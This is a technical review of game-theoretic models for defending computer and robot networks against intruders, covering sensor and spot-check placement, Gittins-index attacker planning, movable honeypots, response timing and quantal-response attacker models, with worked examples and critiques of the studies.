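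Uniformly random checking is also a weak baseline, because it sends inspections to nodes far from the target, where they miss most of the copies. On MARA, the optimised policy with fixed inspection times put 28% of its checks on each of two nodes and 44% on a third, all close to the targets. Rass and colleagues concede that simply checking only the nodes nearest the targets might do about as well there. They did not test that rule, so the study doesn't show how much the game improves on it. There is a stronger case for a full calculation on the MiR100, where routes differ in difficulty. With fixed times, the best policy there put 47%, 37% and 16% of the checks on three nodes and almost none elsewhere.

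Nodes near the target matter so much because a check on a single route stops every copy of the intruder that starts at the inspected node or before it. Moving the check one node closer to the target therefore stops one more copy and loses none. Rass and colleagues generalize this to routes of equal difficulty, concluding that the defender should check the smallest set of nodes that cuts every route, as close to the target as possible.

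Checking the smallest set of machines that cuts every route is not always best. In the network with the gateway, G alone cuts every route. But under the game's rules, a suitable random choice among B, C and E does better than always checking G, because it also stops copies that start beyond the gateway.

The solution includes an optimal mix of routes for the attacker, but Rass and colleagues warn against using it to decide where to look for the intruder, because the game may have other equilibria with quite different routes. The defender's policy is safe to use, since no other equilibrium offers a better guarantee.

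They also hid part of the graph from the defender, for instance by allowing checks at only 75% of the nodes while the intruder could use all of them. This simulates an attack through unknown vulnerabilities. Both policies did worse by roughly the same amount, but the study gives no figures.

### Three levels of knowledge

In Cut-The-Rope, the attacker picks a route in advance and every copy on it follows that route, but Kouam and Rass let each copy plan its own route. They also replace the single spot check with *h* sensors that stay in place until the defender's next visit.

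They model the intruder's plan as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the best next move depends only on the current state. Here the state is the intruder's node and the number of steps taken so far, and a move is one of the arrows leading out of the node. If the intruder knows where the sensors are and inspections come at random times, the chance of success from an unmonitored node *i* is

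$$v_i = \frac{a}{a+d}\,\max_{i \to j} v_j$$

with $v_T = 1$ at the target and $v_j = 0$ at a monitored node. The calculation works backwards from the target. In the example network with *a* = 2, *d* = 1 and no sensors, it gives 2/3 at B, C and E, and 4/9 at D. At A, the intruder compares 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 through B or C with 2/3 × 4/9 = 8/27 through D, and picks a short route.

Kouam and Rass present this as a more flexible attacker, who decides at each node where to go next. But the intruder learns nothing new between inspections, since each step either succeeds or the time runs out, so the best plan from any starting point is a fixed route. For an intruder who sees the sensors, this is the shortest route that avoids them.

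How much the attacker knows changes the results more. In the worst of the three cases Kouam and Rass consider, the attacker sees the placement, and the defender chooses the placement that minimises that attacker's average success over all starting nodes.

An attacker who knows nothing about where the sensors are treats every placement as equally likely. If there are *h* sensors and *n* candidate nodes, the attacker assigns each candidate a probability of *h*/*n* of having a sensor. If every node on the way is a candidate, each extra step looks equally risky, so this attacker also takes the shortest route. The defender can predict this route and choose the best placement against it.

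This makes the uninformed attacker very predictable, and the results can depend on how the calculation breaks ties. In the example network, the routes through B and C look equally good to an uninformed intruder at A. If the program breaks the tie by sending the intruder through B, the defender watches B and the intruder's chance of success is zero. A real intruder who tossed a coin would succeed with probability 0.40. Where a network has several equally short routes, the figures for an uninformed attacker may therefore understate the chance of a successful attack.

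### Shaping what the attacker believes

The defender has deliberately influenced what Kouam and Rass's third attacker believes about the sensors, for example by leaking misleading configuration files. The defender can't know exactly what each attacker will conclude from the leak, so Kouam and Rass describe the possible beliefs with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The defender looks for the sensor placement that gives the attacker the lowest average success over these beliefs.

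There is no formula for that average, so the method draws *K* sample beliefs, finds the attacker's best plan for each and averages the results. For one placement, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$K \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

A defender needs 738 samples to keep the error for one placement to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. Choosing among placements takes more samples, because the defender wants that accuracy for all of them at once. For the 98,280 ways of placing five sensors on the Unguard network, the same reasoning gives about 3,040 samples.

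The placement chosen this way does at least as well, on average over the planted beliefs, as the placement that is best against an attacker who sees everything. This is because the defender can still choose that other placement, and no attacker can beat its limit, whatever they believe. Kouam and Rass use the six-node network to show that the chosen placement can do strictly better.

Suppose the leak makes an intruder at A think that the single sensor is on B with probability 0.45, on C with probability 0.05, and on D or E with probability 0.25 each. To the intruder, the route through B then seems to have a 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 chance of success, and the route through C a 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 chance. The intruder goes through C, so the defender should hint at B and watch C. Kouam and Rass mistakenly send the intruder through B, the node the intruder thinks is more likely to have the sensor. The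 network is symmetrical, so their argument works if B and C are swapped, and the intruder's chance of success still falls from 0.80 to 0.

The deception works only on intruders who believe the leak. The others will go through B and succeed with probability 0.80. If a fraction *f* of intruders believe the leak, the overall chance of a successful intrusion is 0.80(1 − *f*). The even random draw between B and C guarantees 0.40, so the deception is better only if it fools more than half of the intruders. Kouam and Rass don't show this in their comparison, because they allow only fixed placements and so compare the deception with 0.80.

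### Results on MARA, the MiR100 and Unguard

Kouam and Rass tested the three cases on the two robots and on the Unguard demonstration system, with the attacker taking an average of two steps per inspection. They compared the optimal sensor placements with random ones and with those chosen by a shortest-path rule, which assumes that the intruder takes the shortest path to a target.

On the MARA graph trimmed to nine nodes, the optimal placements again concentrated on the nodes closest to the two targets, and they beat both simpler rules. The best placement against a fully informed attacker did less well against attackers with planted beliefs, as expected, because the defender had prepared for a different opponent.

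On the MiR100, all three cases gave the same placement. With five sensors, the defender watches nodes 15, 8, 7, 9 and 11. Few routes avoid the bottlenecks, so an intruder gains little from knowing where the sensors are. From entry point 4, for example, the only way to target 14 is through node 7.

With one sensor, the shortest-path rule also picks node 15 and does as well as the optimal placement. The optimal placement's advantage grows with the number of sensors. With five, the intruder's reported chance of success is 0.167 under the shortest-path rule and 0.025 under the optimal placement. Random placements give the intruder, on average, about twice the chance of success it has under the optimal placement, and the results vary widely between draws.

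The figure of 0.025 is hard to reconcile with the stated assumptions. If any route to a target remains open, the intruder could start at the last node before the target and would succeed from there with probability 2/3. The MiR100 graph has 12 non-target nodes, so with equal weights that position alone would bring the average to at least 0.056. The calculation therefore seems to have weighted the starting points differently, and the ranking of the rules deserves more trust than the exact numbers.

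The intruder has many more options in Unguard, whose graph came from an AI tool. Its 33 nodes and 57 arrows form four largely independent lines of attack, each with its own alternatives. The three cases led to different placements on this graph.

The best nodes to monitor on Unguard are those that several attacks share. For example, an intruder can reach node 5, a database, either by inserting commands into a query or by making a server send requests on the intruder's behalf, and one sensor there blocks both attacks. With optimal placements, the intruder's chance of success fell from about 0.375 with one sensor to 0.09 with five. Under the shortest-path rule, it hardly fell and was still 0.275 with five sensors, because the intruder switched to a parallel route when one was blocked.

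An optimal placement can't score worse than other placements on the payoff it was designed to minimise, so only the size of the gap is informative. A threefold difference on Unguard is large, and it fits the idea that calculating the placement matters most when the intruder has many alternatives. But as in the 2023 study, the comparison leaves out the obvious rule of watching the nodes next to the targets, even though Kouam and Rass recommend giving those nodes priority.

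The chances also cover only a single interval between inspections. If each interval gave the intruder an independent 0.09 chance, the cumulative chance would pass one half by the eighth interval. The protection this offers depends on how the defender responds to what the sensors find in the meantime.

### Imperfect sensors, fixed placements and unused alerts

Kouam and Rass assume that a sensor catches every intruder who reaches its node, so a second sensor further along the same route helps only against intruders who start beyond the first. Real sensors miss some intruders, and a second one on the route gives another chance to detect them. A model that assumes perfect sensors will therefore tend to spread sensors over too many routes.

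The 2023 study describes a simple correction for spot checks. If a check at node *c* works with probability $p_c$, the intruder's chance of reaching the target becomes

$$p_c \times (\text{chance if the check works}) + (1-p_c) \times (\text{chance if it fails})$$

The rest of the calculation stays the same. The researchers did not run the robot experiments with this change.

Cut-The-Rope lets the defender randomise, but Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements. A fixed placement can do as well as randomising on average and still do much worse for some starting points. In the example network, always watching E gives the best average, but it leaves an intruder at B with a 0.67 chance of success, which randomising could cut to 0.44.

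A more serious limitation is that the defender can't use alerts to decide where to place sensors next. Kouam and Rass's sensors trigger repairs automatically, but the defender doesn't see the alerts in time, perhaps because someone analyses the records offline only now and then. Before each placement, the defender assumes again that the intruder could be anywhere. Many organisations do get alerts in time to act on them, and ignoring them would waste useful information. Rass and colleagues suggest giving more weight to starting points where there are signs of an intruder.

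Even rough evidence can change the best choice. Suppose the defender of the example network thinks the intruder is probably still at A and considers the other four positions equally likely. With *a* = 2, *d* = 1 and one step per arrow, always watching E remains the best policy if the chance that the intruder is at A is below 1/3. Above 1/3, the defender should watch B and C with probability 3/7 each and E with probability 1/7.

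## Attackers who switch routes and defenders who move their monitors

An intruder who fails to get into one machine can try another, and a defender who gets an alert can move monitors closer to the intruder. In most of the models so far, the attacker instead picks one route and follows it, and the defender changes nothing until the attack ends or the next inspection. If either side can adapt during an attack, the machines that most need protection may be different.

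### Attackers who switch after a failure

In *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, Ling, Černý and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can switch routes at any time. Several separate routes lead to one target. Each route is a chain of controls, such as a firewall, a password check and a virus scanner, which the attacker has to break in order. An attempt on control *e* takes time $\ell_e$ and succeeds with a probability that depends on how many earlier attempts failed. After a set number of failures, the control locks the attacker out permanently.

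The defender in this game sets delays instead of selecting machines. A fixed total of delay, scaled to 1, has to cover all the controls. The attacker's payoff is discounted time, so the defender solves

$$\min_{\ell}\,\max_{\pi}\; E\left[e^{-rT}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e \ell_e = 1, \qquad \ell_e \ge 0$$

where π is the attacker's plan, a rule for the next move after every possible run of successes and failures.

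If $\ell_e$ is a detection rate instead of a delay, the same game describes monitoring, and $e^{-r\ell_e}$ is the chance that one attempt goes unnoticed. A sensor that catches 60% of attempts has $r\ell_e = -\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, the same logarithmic length that the shortest-path method uses. Unlike in that method, the intruder faces the sensor again at every attempt, so only 6.4% of intruders get through three attempts unnoticed.

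The defender does not need to randomise here. Since $e^{-rT}$ is convex in the delays, replacing a random division of delay with its average never helps the attacker. The best fixed division is therefore optimal even if the attacker knows it. This argument does not apply to a single monitor, which the defender cannot split between B and C.

Ling and colleagues illustrate switching with a case that fits the two short routes of the example network. Suppose each route requires one login, at B or at C, and every attempt takes an hour. B allows two attempts, the first of which works with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. C allows one, which works with probability 0.7. The attacker starts with B. If the first attempt fails, a second attempt at B is less likely to work than an attempt at C, so the attacker switches to C and returns to B only if C fails too.

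This attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.976, compared with 0.92 for one who never leaves B. An attacker who tried B twice before C would have the same chance of success but would take slightly longer on average.

### The Gittins index

Planning becomes much harder with more routes, because the best move could depend on the state of every route. One of Ling and colleagues' tests has 100 routes with about 15 states each, which gives roughly $15^{100}$ combined states, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁷. In 1979, John Gittins found a way to avoid this difficulty in the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. Each machine gets a number, now called its Gittins index, and the gambler always plays the machine with the highest index.

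The index is easiest to understand as a price. Suppose success is worth 1 to the attacker, and someone offers a payment γ for giving up on a control. The index is the payment at which the attacker would be equally happy to accept or to try again. If failures never improve the odds, an attacker who is indifferent now would accept the payment after one more failure. Writing β for $e^{-r\ell}$ and *p* for the chance of success, the index satisfies

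$$\gamma = \beta\,\bigl(p + (1-p)\gamma\bigr), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = \frac{\beta p}{1-\beta(1-p)}$$

At a discount rate of 0.5 per hour, the index is 0.55 for the first attempt at B, 0.52 for the attempt at C and 0.48 for the second attempt at B, so the attacker makes them in that order. The reward for getting past a control in the middle of a chain is the chance to attack the remaining controls, so its index depends on the rest of the chain.

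The attacker can calculate an index for each route separately because a route does not change while the attacker works on another. The attacker then needs about 1,500 indices, one for each state of each route, instead of a plan for 4 × 10¹¹⁷ combinations of states. Ling and colleagues calculate the indices faster by using three facts: a route that has locked the attacker out has an index of 0, a further failure never raises a route's index, and breaking a control never lowers it.

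A shortcut applies when each route has only one control. If failures never improve the odds, the attacker should always try the control with the highest chance of success. If failures never worsen the odds, the attacker should pick one route and stay on it. The first rule holds only when all attempts take equally long. For example, at the same discount rate, a six-minute attempt that works half the time has an index of 0.91, while an hour-long attempt that works 60% of the time has an index of 0.48.

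The index rule can fail if something links the routes. For example, a defender who tightens the login at C after failed attempts at B changes a route that the attacker is not using. Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because a password that fails at B may be out of date and so less likely to work at C. Both kinds of link are common in real networks, where machines often share accounts and a central alarm system.

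### Preparing for the wrong attacker

Once the indices give the attacker's best plan, the defender can improve the delays step by step. Ling and colleagues use regret matching, which starts by dividing the delay evenly among the controls, computes the attacker's best plan against that division, and moves delay to the controls where it would have weakened that plan most. The average of the divisions it tries approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Because the problem is convex, the method does not get stuck at a poor solution.

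A greedy attacker always makes the attempt with the best discounted chance of immediate success. Ling and colleagues prove that the best defence against such an attacker can be arbitrarily bad against one who plans ahead.

For example, suppose the defender has 5 hours of delay to divide between the logins at B and C, and the discount rate is 0.5 per hour. An attempt at B always works. An attempt at C works one time in twenty, and C allows 100 attempts. If the defender puts all 5 hours on B, an attack there is worth $e^{-2.5}$ ≈ 0.082. A single attempt at C is worth only 0.05, so the greedy attacker chooses B and the defence looks strong. But attempts at C take no time, and an attacker who keeps trying there gets in with probability 0.994. Moving 0.65 hours of delay to C, applied at each attempt, would have limited any attacker to an expected value of about 0.115.

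The experiments used three, five or eight routes with three controls each, and each control locked the attacker out after four failures. Ling and colleagues drew the success probabilities at random and averaged the results over five draws. The table shows the attacker's discounted payoff in four of the settings.

| Routes | Discount rate | Defence for the best attacker | Defence for a greedy attacker, as the defender expects | Defence for a greedy attacker, against the best attacker |
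|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.16 |

With eight routes and a discount rate of 2, a defender who assumed the attacker was greedy would expect a payoff of 0.16 but could face one of 0.70. More routes help the attacker because the defender has to spread the same delay over more of them.

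The last row suggests that part of the gap arises because the search missed the best defence against a greedy attacker. The defence in the third column holds every attacker, including a greedy one, to at most 0.060. The best defence against a greedy attacker could not score worse than that, yet the one in the table scores 0.077. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss the optimum, because the problem is no longer convex when the attacker follows a rule of thumb. The table therefore probably exaggerates the harm from using the wrong model of the attacker, at least at high discount rates.

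Ling and colleagues computed the optimal delays in 6 to 20 seconds with exact formulas, compared with 10 to 15 minutes when they estimated the effect of each delay from simulated attacks. Small errors in the assumed success probabilities made little difference, which is reassuring because the researchers consider these probabilities among the hardest things to estimate in cybersecurity.

### Routes that share a control

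The routes in Ling and colleagues' game share only the target. Real routes often share a control too, like the gateway G that every attack passes through in one version of the example network. Tan and colleagues extend the method to series-parallel graphs, which are built by joining controls, and then the resulting pieces, end to end or side by side. The gateway followed by three alternative routes is one such graph.

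Their example of a slow, certain route and a risky one shows the effect of sharing. With a discount rate of 1, the slow route, a single safe control, is worth $e^{-2.5}$ ≈ 0.082. The risky route starts at a gate that takes 1 unit of time and always opens. With one weak control behind the gate it was worth only 0.033, but the full example has 20 of them, each allowing a single attempt that takes 0.1 units and works one time in ten. The attacker who opens the gate tries the weak controls one after another, which is worth

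$$e^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{20} 0.1 \times 0.9^{\,i-1}\, e^{-0.1i} \approx 0.176$$

All 20 attempts fail 12% of the time, and the attacker can then fall back on the safe control. This adds only 0.0005, because so much time has passed, and brings the total to 0.177.

With two weak controls, the value of opening the gate is 0.080, not quite enough to make it worth opening, but a third weak control raises that value to 0.099.

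An analyst who listed the 20 routes separately, each with its own copy of the gate, would miss this, because every route would seem to require opening another gate. The safe control would then look best no matter how many weak ones there were, and the analyst would estimate the risk at 0.082, less than half its true value.

The gate is also the best place for extra delay. Adding 0.5 units there cuts the attacker's payoff to 0.107. Spreading the same 0.5 units over the 20 weak controls cuts it only to 0.157, because the attacker tries fewer than nine of them on average. Adding the delay to the safe control barely changes the payoff.

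Tan and colleagues prove that an index rule is still optimal on series-parallel graphs. The index of a control depends on its own record of failures and on everything behind it, but not on the alternatives beside it. If the attacker sometimes has to break all of several parallel branches instead of any one of them, the rule no longer works and finding the best plan becomes NP-hard.

Tan and colleagues' method computed the indices within 15 seconds on every network in their tests, while a standard solver failed to finish in 15 minutes. Optimising the delays took longer. On a published model of an attack on administrator rights, it took 11 minutes with eight processor cores, compared with nearly four hours for a method that samples simulated attacks. Sampling was faster on networks made up mostly of parallel routes. For separate chains with 400 controls in total, Tan and colleagues' method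 took about an hour and Ling and colleagues' method took five.

These tests measured computing time, not how much better the resulting defences were. The two models based on real attacks were also small, with 11 and 12 controls. Tan and colleagues made them harder to solve by allowing 10,000 failures in total, or more than 800 per control, far more than a typical login page permits.

### Moving a decoy after an alert

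In both of these games, the defender sets the delays once and then waits. Horák's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability*, includes a game in which the defender reacts. Horák and four colleagues first published this game in 2019 in *Optimizing honeypot strategies against dynamic lateral movement using partially observable stochastic games*. A honeypot is a decoy, in this case a fake weakness on one of the links between machines.

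The intruder starts with one machine and picks a route to the target from any machine they control. The defender places decoys on some of the links. Crossing a decoy adds to the intruder's cost and alerts the defender. The intruder notices too, and in the worst case learns where all the decoys are. Both sides then choose again. The intruder keeps every machine taken so far, and the defender can move the decoys. The game ends when the intruder reaches the target. The defender tries to make the intruder's total cost as high as possible.

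In the example network with its earlier attack times, each link on the short routes takes 1 hour, and a single decoy adds 3 hours to the link it sits on. A defender who never moves the decoy can guarantee an average attack time of 3.5 hours, as before, by tossing a coin to choose between the links into B and C.

Now suppose the defender can move the decoy after an alert. If the intruder hits it on the way into B, the defender knows that the intruder holds A and B. The intruder can go straight on to T or go back and try C, and the remaining time in hours is:

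| New position of the decoy | Straight on from B | Back through C |
|---|---|---|
| Between B and T | 4 | 2 |
| Between A and C | 1 | 6.5 |

The 6.5 hours include another round. An intruder who hits the decoy again on the way into C has spent 4 hours and can reach T in one step over either of two links. The defender then puts the decoy on one of those links at random, which adds an average of 2.5 hours.

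The defender's best mix puts the decoy between B and T with probability 11/15 and between A and C otherwise. The intruder then needs 3.2 more hours on average either way. An intruder who hits the first decoy therefore takes 7.2 hours in total, compared with 5 if the decoy stays put. Moving the decoy raises the average on the short routes to 4.6 hours, so the unwatched long route becomes the fastest. The defender can now guarantee 4 hours with the same decoy, and slightly more by sometimes watching the long route.

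The decoy's position along a route now also matters. A fixed decoy delays the intruder equally on the link into B and on the link from B to T, but the link into B is better for a defender who can react, because an alert on the last link comes too late to help. In the Cut-The-Rope game, by contrast, the best spot checks were close to the target, because the defender did not know where the intruder had started and could not use alerts.

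### Keeping track of an unseen intruder

Horák's game is a partially observable stochastic game. In a stochastic game, the players' choices, possibly combined with chance, move the game from one state to another. Partial observability means that at least one player cannot see the current state. Here the state is the set of machines the intruder controls, and the defender learns about it only from alerts.

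Such games are extremely hard to solve when neither side sees everything. The defender has to consider what the intruder believes, what the intruder thinks the defender believes, and so on. Horák avoids this by assuming that the intruder knows everything except where the defender is about to put the decoys. The defender's guarantee therefore also holds against intruders who know less.

The defender's belief is a probability for each possible set of compromised machines, and an alert changes it by Bayes' rule. In one of Horák's examples, the defender assigns probability 0.7 to the intruder holding only the entry machine and 0.3 to the intruder holding a second machine as well. In the first case, the intruder takes a route that crosses the decoy. In the second, the intruder picks one of three routes with equal probability, and two of them cross it. The chance of an alert is therefore 0.7 +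 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. After an alert, the probability that the intruder held the second machine falls from 0.3 to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

This update depends on assumed probabilities for the intruder's choice of route, which a real intruder may not follow. As a safeguard, Horák's method requires each new plan to preserve the guarantee that the earlier plan relied on, even if the defender's belief is wrong.

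The number of possible sets doubles with every extra machine. The example network has at most 17 states, including the end of the game, but a network of 17 machines can have 32,769. In *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019) replace the full belief with one number for each machine, the probability that the intruder controls it.

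The short description leaves out how the intruder's chances of holding different machines are related. Suppose the intruder has a 50% chance of holding B and a 50% chance of holding C. The intruder might be certain to hold exactly one of them, or might have an equal chance of holding both or neither, and the description is the same in either case. The method assumes whichever case is worst for the defender, so its estimate of the intruder's cost can be too low but not too high, and the guarantee still holds.

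The solution algorithm keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the intruder's remaining cost. It simulates likely situations and narrows the gap between the two estimates in each, stopping when the gap at the start of the game is small enough.

Horák and colleagues tested the short description with one decoy on random networks. The method that tracks every possible set ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 machines, while the new one solved networks with 17 machines using less than a gigabyte. On networks of 5 to 10 machines, where both methods worked, the new method worsened the defender's result by at most about 1%. The version in Horák's thesis allows several decoys. It uses the double oracle method to avoid listing every way of placing them and can handle networks of twenty or more machines. Nguemkam, Anwar and colleagues later reported in *Optimal Honeypot Allocation Using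 Core Attack Graph in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that reducing the attack graph to a core allows even larger networks without a loss of quality.

Horák and colleagues compared ways of solving the game but did not compare movable decoys with fixed ones, so their tests do not show how much a defender gains by reacting. The gain in the example network depends on decoys that never miss an intruder and that the defender can move before the intruder's next step. The defender in the game also cannot learn from a lack of alerts, because if no alert comes, the intruder has already reached the target. A real defender might reasonably relax, or move the decoys anyway, after several weeks without an alert.

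### When to respond

An early alert leaves plenty of time to respond but may not show where the intruder is going. *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) models this trade-off as a zero-sum game. An attacker heads for one of several targets, and the defender watches every step. At some point the defender must choose one target to protect and cannot change the choice afterwards. The protection is more likely to work if the attacker is still far away.

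The worked example has two targets, and the attacker is equally likely to be heading for either. The direct route to each target is 3 units long and reveals the target after the first unit. Each target also has an indirect route of 4 units, and the two indirect routes share their first 2 units. If the defender picks the right target, the protection works with a probability equal to one quarter of the attacker's remaining distance. The table gives the defender's chance of success.

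| Defender's decision | Direct route | Indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| Commit at the start | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Wait for the first step | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A defender who commits at the start has to guess the target and is right half the time. Waiting helps against the direct route, because the defender learns the target from the first step, while the attacker still has 2 units to go. If the attacker takes the indirect route, the first step gives no information about the target, so the defender can either guess then or wait one more step and be sure of the target when only 1 unit remains. Either choice succeeds a quarter of the time.

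The defender's best policy is to commit at the start with probability 2/3 and wait otherwise. This gives a 5/12 chance of success (about 0.42) whichever kind of route the attacker takes. The attacker's best reply is to take the direct route with probability 2/3.

The result depends on how quickly the protection loses its value. If the protection always worked when the attacker was at least 3 units away, an immediate guess would succeed half the time against both kinds of route, and the defender should never wait. Before deciding how much evidence to wait for, a network defender therefore needs to know how long it takes to isolate a server or reset its passwords.

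Larger versions of the game have too many possible policies to list, so Bernardini and colleagues use fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly chooses its best response to the other's average behaviour so far. To find the defender's best response, they work backwards along the possible routes and compare, at each step, the value of committing now with the value of waiting.

Tests of the method used a 30 × 30 grid and a street map of Shanghai, with two to five targets. The method did better than committing at the start to the farthest target, and better than waiting until the attacker had come within half the original distance of a target. Its advantage was especially large with many targets. Neither map is a computer network, and a defender who sees every step has much better information than most security teams. The game also doesn't model how the attacker chooses a target, because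 both players take the probability of each target as given.

*Learning Security Strategies* (2022) uses an optimal stopping game with weaker information to study when a defender should respond in an IT network. The best strategies have thresholds, so the defender can follow a fairly simple rule about when to act.

Stopping an intruder as soon as possible is not always best, even when the defender is sure they have detected one. Horák's thesis includes another game in which an intruder moves through three layers of a network and can steal data or cause immediate damage. After detecting the intruder, the defender can block them, though they may get back in unnoticed, or keep them busy with partly false data. The intruder doesn't know whether they have been detected, so in this game the attacker, rather than the defender, has to reason from a belief about the other side.

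If the defender always blocks at once, the expected loss is 429, in units that Horák set after talking to an expert. An intruder who is still inside then knows that nobody has noticed them yet and can keep stealing data with confidence. Always deceiving fails too, because the intruder comes to suspect that the data are worthless and causes damage instead. The best policy mixes the two according to how suspicious the intruder should be, and cuts the expected loss to 282. Under this policy, the intruder eventually believes there is about a 50% chance that they have been detected, and still considers it worthwhile to steal data. Against an intruder who plays the best response and does not give up, the defender waits 4.6 steps on average between the first alert and the block. Further alerts in that time can help the defender avoid blocking a legitimate user.

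## Attackers who do not choose the best route

In the games so far, the attacker usually finds the best route against the defender's strategy. Real intruders may not, for example because they have mapped only part of the network or are repeating a technique that worked last time. The defender can ignore such mistakes and rely on the minimax guarantee, or try to predict them and watch the routes that intruders are most likely to take.

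### What the minimax guarantee covers

A minimax strategy keeps the attacker's average payoff at or below the value *v* on every route in the attack graph, and therefore on any mix of routes. This limit applies whether the attacker chooses by planning, habit or error.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays on routes in the graph and does not know where the monitors currently are, and only if the payoffs in the model are right. If an attack along an unwatched short route in the example network actually succeeded with probability 0.90 instead of 0.80, the even mix of B and C would give the attacker a 0.45 chance of success instead of 0.40. The guarantee is also an average over the random draws, so an intruder who happens to pick the open short route still succeeds with probability 0.80.

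To get the guarantee, the defender gives up exploiting an intruder's predictable mistakes. The table gives the chance of reaching T for three kinds of intruder.

| Intruder | Monitor always on B | Even mix of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes through B | 0 | 0.40 |
| Picks one of the three routes at random | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Knows the defender's policy | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A fixed monitor on B would stop every attack by the first intruder, while the even mix stops only half. Against the second intruder, the even mix gives (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.35)/3, or about 0.38, and no other strategy does better. In this network, the defender can improve on the even mix only if the intruder favours one short route over the other, or takes the long route more than about 53% of the time.

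### Quantal response

The most common model of an imperfect attacker is quantal response, in which better routes are more likely but not certain. Against the defender's strategy *x*, the attacker takes route *r* with probability

$$y_r = \frac{e^{\lambda u(x,r)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda u(x,k)}}$$

The parameter λ measures how closely the attacker's choice of route follows the payoffs. At λ = 0 every route is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. With λ = 5, an attacker facing the even mix in the example network takes each short route 36% of the time and the long one 28%, and succeeds with probability 0.386.

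The even mix is also the best defence against this intruder, whatever the value of λ. Watching B more than C would draw the intruder towards C, and watching the long route would make both short routes safer for the intruder.

The answer can change if the long route is better for the attacker. If that route succeeds with probability 0.50 when unwatched, the minimax mix from earlier (4/9 on B, 4/9 on C and 1/9 on the long route) limits every attacker's success probability to 0.444. Against a quantal response attacker with λ = 2, the defender does slightly better by leaving the long route unwatched and splitting monitoring evenly between B and C. That attacker takes the long route only 38% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.438 overall. But an attacker who chose the best route would always take the long one and succeed with probability 0.50, so the defender would risk raising the success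 probability by 0.056 to lower it by 0.006.

Quantal response also makes the defender's problem harder to solve. The defender now minimises

$$\frac{\sum_r e^{\lambda u(x,r)}\,u(x,r)}{\sum_r e^{\lambda u(x,r)}}$$

This is not a linear program, because moving a monitor changes the attacker's choices as well as the payoffs. One approach is to guess a value δ and check whether some strategy satisfies

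$$\sum_r e^{\lambda u(x,r)}\bigl(u(x,r)-\delta\bigr) \le 0$$

If a defence passes this check, the defender can hold the attacker to δ and should try a lower guess. Otherwise the guess was too low. This method removes the fraction, but the check can still have several local optima. In *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang (2014) found a change of variables that makes the check convex when the defender protects separate targets and can combine resources freely. For networks, Yang used a local search from many random starting points, which may miss the best defence.

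Other models change what the attacker perceives. In anchoring theory, as Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, describe it, people see probabilities as closer to equal than they are. If *q* is the true probability of one of *n* possibilities, the attacker perceives

$$q' = (1-\delta)\,q + \frac{\delta}{n}$$

where δ is now the strength of the bias. Suppose the defender of the network with the better long route watches only B and C, with probability 1/2 each. An intruder with δ = 0.5 thinks the monitor is on B or C with probability 3/8 each and on D or E with probability 1/8 each. The long route then seems to succeed with probability 0.375 and a short one with 0.50. The intruder takes a short route and actually succeeds with probability 0.40, less than the minimax value of 0.444.

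Żychowski and Mańdziuk trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from past attacks, without specifying the attacker's bias. It did well on 90 simulated games based on packet inspection, but it learned from 5,000 examples for each game. Few defenders will have that much data about one kind of intruder, and a simulated attacker follows its assumed bias more closely than a person would.

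### Recursive logit

The quantal response formula has a term for every route, and a network can have billions. Recursive logit, which comes from research on how travellers choose routes, gives the same kind of probabilities one step at a time. Suppose each node *i* has a utility $v_i$ for the attacker, usually negative because it represents effort or risk, and that utilities add up along a route. Set $Z_T = 1$ at the target and work backwards:

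$$Z_i = e^{v_i/\mu}\sum_{i \to j} Z_j$$

At node *i*, the attacker moves to *j* with probability proportional to $Z_j$, which depends on everything beyond *j*. Multiplying these probabilities along a route gives quantal response over whole routes, with μ in the role of 1/λ.

For example, suppose B, C, D and E each take the intruder one unit of effort, and μ = 1. Then $Z_B = Z_C = Z_E = e^{-1}$ and $Z_D = e^{-2}$. From A, the intruder goes to B or C with probability 0.42 each and to D with probability 0.16. If monitoring makes B take one more unit of effort, the probabilities become 0.21 for B, 0.58 for C and 0.21 for D.

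*Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to a defender who chooses how often to protect each critical node. The attacker may pass several of these nodes, and the defender's payoff depends on which ones. The game need not be zero-sum. Solving one system of linear equations, with one equation per node, replaces summing over routes and also gives the direction in which to adjust the defence. But the problem still has local optima and is NP-hard in the limiting case of a perfectly rational attacker.

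To get a guarantee, Mai and colleagues first solve a simpler problem in which the attacker passes only one critical node. A change of variables makes each step of that problem convex. The quality of the answer depends on two numbers, β₁ and β₂, that measure how much weight the attacker gives to routes with several critical nodes. If the defender's payoffs are never negative, the solution achieves at least

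$$\frac{1}{(1+\beta_1)(1+\beta_2)}$$

of the best possible result, or 83% if both numbers are 0.1.

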